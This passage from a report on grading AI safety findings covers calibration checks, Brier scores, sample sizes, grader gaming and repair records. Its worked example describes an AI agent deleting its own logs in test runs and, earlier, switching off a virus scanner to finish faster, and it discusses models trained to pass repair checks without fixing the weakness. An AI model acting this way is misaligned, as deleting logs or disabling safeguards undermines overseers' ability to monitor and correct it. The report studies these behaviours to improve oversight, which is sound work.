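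When the two sides compare grades, the developer argues that nobody was harmed, that the engineers will change the permission next week, and that the system copies each log to another server every ten minutes. The grader rejects the first argument because she has already recorded harm done separately. She rejects the second because a promise does not change the risk on the day of the grade, although similar offers swayed auditors in experiments. The third is relevant, so she checks it, finds that the copying works in two of the product's three versions, and lowers her grade to high. The developer still wants moderate, so the dispute goes to a panel of other graders, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest for contested findings. The panel chooses high, and the developer's disagreement stays on the record.

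The panel also notices a low-graded finding from January, in which the same agent switched off a virus scanner to finish a task faster. Both findings have the same recorded cause, so the panel grades them jointly as critical.

| Field | Register entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Agent deleted its log in 3 of 200 test runs |
| Harm done | Level 1 |
| Possible harm | Level 4 |
| Reach | Organisation-wide: nobody reviews agents' permissions, which also affects the virus scanner |
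| First grades, 5 March | Developer: moderate; independent grader: critical |
| Final grade, 12 March | High; developer disagrees |
| Reason for change | Log copies work in two of three product versions |
| Related finding | Virus scanner switched off, January, graded low; joint grade critical |
| Repair, 19 March | Permission removed; no deletions in 200 new runs |
| Outcome | Due on 12 March next year, from a panel that cannot see the grades |

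Even a critical grade implies a 95% chance that no serious failure will follow within the year, so a year without one doesn't show that moderate was the right grade.

### Checking the forecasts

Before anyone tests the grades, the register's staff write down what counts as a serious failure or a recurrence and how to link it to an earlier finding. A panel that can't see the grades then applies those rules. The panel also records failures it can't link to any earlier finding, because nobody can calculate sensitivity without them.

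The first test is calibration, which compares each forecast with how often the event happened. Suppose the panel has followed 1,000 findings for a year and counted the recurrences.

| Grade | Forecast | Findings | Recurrences expected | Recurrences observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 30% | 100 | 30 | 27 |
| High | 15% | 200 | 30 | 34 |
| Moderate | 5% | 300 | 15 | 24 |
| Low | 1% | 400 | 4 | 5 |

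Counts normally differ somewhat from the forecast. With *n* findings and a forecast probability of *p*, the count typically varies by about √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which is 3.8 for the moderate findings. Their 24 recurrences exceed the forecast by nine, more than twice the typical variation, so graders probably give the moderate grade to some findings that deserve a higher one. The counts for the other three grades are within the normal range.

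The Brier score sums up all the forecasts in one number. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. A critical finding that recurs adds (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 to the total, and one that doesn't adds 0.09. The score for the whole table is 0.075. Since 90 of the 1,000 findings recurred, a forecast of 9% for every finding would have scored 0.082. The grades therefore did about 8% better than a flat forecast that used a rate nobody could have known in advance.

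The Brier score is much less useful for rare failures. In the invented table from the start, 4% of critical findings and 2% of the others led to a serious failure. Forecasts of 4% and 2% would score 0.02336, and a forecast of 2.4% for every finding would score 0.02342, so the score hardly changes even though critical findings carry twice the risk. For serious failures, researchers should also compare the failure rates of different grades directly.

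### How many findings a test needs

The accounting studies give an idea of how large a difference to expect. In the matched comparison by Donelson and colleagues, fraud followed 2.49% of company-years with a material weakness and 0.92% of those without. The number of cases that researchers need in each group to detect such a difference is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

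*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With failure rates of 2.49% and 0.92%, *n* is about 1,060 per group. Donelson and colleagues had 1,406.

AI developers would struggle to match that. Critical findings should be a minority, and if they are a tenth of the total, the test needs about 805 of them and 7,250 others. If five developers each registered 300 findings a year, they would need more than five years to collect 805 critical findings, and another year to see what followed the last of them. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months. At that rate, each developer would release about 30 models while the findings were being collected, so results from the early grades might no longer apply to the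 current ones.

Findings from the same developer also tell researchers less than findings from separate companies. If *k* developers each supply *m* findings, and a share *ρ* of the variation in outcomes depends on which developer it was, the findings are worth only this many independent ones for estimating an overall failure rate:

effective number = *km* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With five developers, 400 findings each and *ρ* of just 0.01, the 2,000 findings provide about as much information as 400 independent ones. More findings from the same five developers could never raise that number above 500. Comparing high and low grades within each developer avoids much of this problem, but if a single failure follows ten findings about the same model, it could still be counted as ten correct or ten incorrect predictions.

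The test is much easier when the outcome is more common. Researchers need only about 120 findings of each grade to distinguish a 30% recurrence rate from a 15% one, and the five developers could register that many within a year. Restatements in accounting are also common enough to make testing easier. In Scholz's data, serious restatements followed 7.8% of reports with a material weakness and 2.2% of those without, and detecting a difference of that size takes about 230 cases per group.

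Besides recurrences, developers could count:

- alerts of moderate severity or above from the monitors that watch real use
- incidents at level 2, such as a loss of $10,000 to $1 million
- near misses that could have reached level 3
- the same weakness in the next model

None of these is the failure that people fear most. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, draws a lesson from medicine, where a substitute measure such as a blood test is useful evidence about survival only if it predicts survival in the same kind of patient. The material weakness grade predicted restatements better than it predicted fraud, so a grade that predicts recurrences well might still predict serious failures poorly. The register should keep tracking serious failures for as long as they take to appear, and researchers should check whether the findings that recur are also the ones that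 lead to them.

### How graders could game the scheme

The simplest way to avoid a bad grade is not to record the finding. An engineer can mention the deleted log in conversation, call it an ordinary bug and fix it. So the second grader should also read a random sample of raw test transcripts, and the register's staff should question any developer that reports far fewer findings per thousand test runs than its competitors.

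Developers could also pressure the independent grader during the discussion. Researchers can compare her first and final grades to see whether she lowers many from critical to high but almost never raises one. That pattern could also arise without pressure, because developers have more reason to bring up reassuring facts than alarming ones. If those facts explain the changes, the final grades should predict serious failures better than the first grades do, and researchers can check whether they do.

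Publishing graders' Brier scores would do little to discourage undergrading. If a grader believes the chance of a failure is *q* but forecasts *p*, her expected score worsens by (*p* − *q*)². Calling a 5% risk 0.5% therefore adds only about 0.002, which would hardly worry someone who might lose a contract. Overstating the risk of a serious failure by the same amount adds just as little, and a nervous grader may call everything critical, much as software scorers rate many flaws as severe. Checking calibration would eventually expose both habits, but regrading would expose them sooner.

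If the scheme uses recurrences, a developer that knows how testers will check a repair can also train its model to pass that check without removing the underlying weakness. Secret retests should help, but perhaps not always. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI developers tried to do well on published tests. Hiding the details of the tests reduced the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests but increased it on a few. The simulation is more a source of ideas than evidence about real companies, so the register's staff should compare recurrences in secret retests with those in real use.

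### How to record repairs

A repair never changes the grade. The register records the repair separately, with the date, what the developer changed, who checked the change and how many times they tested it.

A clean result can mean very little if there are too few retests. Kaur calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, and that the number needed rises in proportion to the harm's rarity. For the log-deleting agent, 200 clean runs would be good evidence that the original rate of 1.5% had fallen. But if the repair had only reduced the rate to 0.1%, the agent would have an 82% chance of passing all 200 runs. At 10,000 customer runs a day, it would then delete about ten logs a day. Retesting should also cover new problems that the repair may have caused.

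Researchers can allow for repairs by counting recurrences per month that a weakness was open. Suppose a developer repairs 100 critical findings after one month each, and two recur before repair and none afterward. The developer leaves 100 moderate findings unrepaired for a year, and six recur. The recurrence rate per finding is 2% for critical findings and 6% for moderate ones. But the critical weaknesses were open for only 100 months in total, and the moderate ones for about 1,200. While open, the critical weaknesses therefore recurred four times as often, at 2 per 100 months against 0.5. The same method works when a developer withdraws a model early.

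Counting open time doesn't remove every bias, since developers will first repair whatever worries them most, and their worries may be better informed than the grades. For low and moderate findings, they could remove this bias by choosing at random what to repair. If they have time to repair only 50 of 100 similar findings this month, a random choice would give researchers a fair comparison between repaired and unrepaired weaknesses. It would be wrong to leave high or critical findings to chance, so for those the grader can make two forecasts, one for the weakness as it stands and one for after the planned repair. Researchers can check the first against the period before the repair and the second against the period after it.
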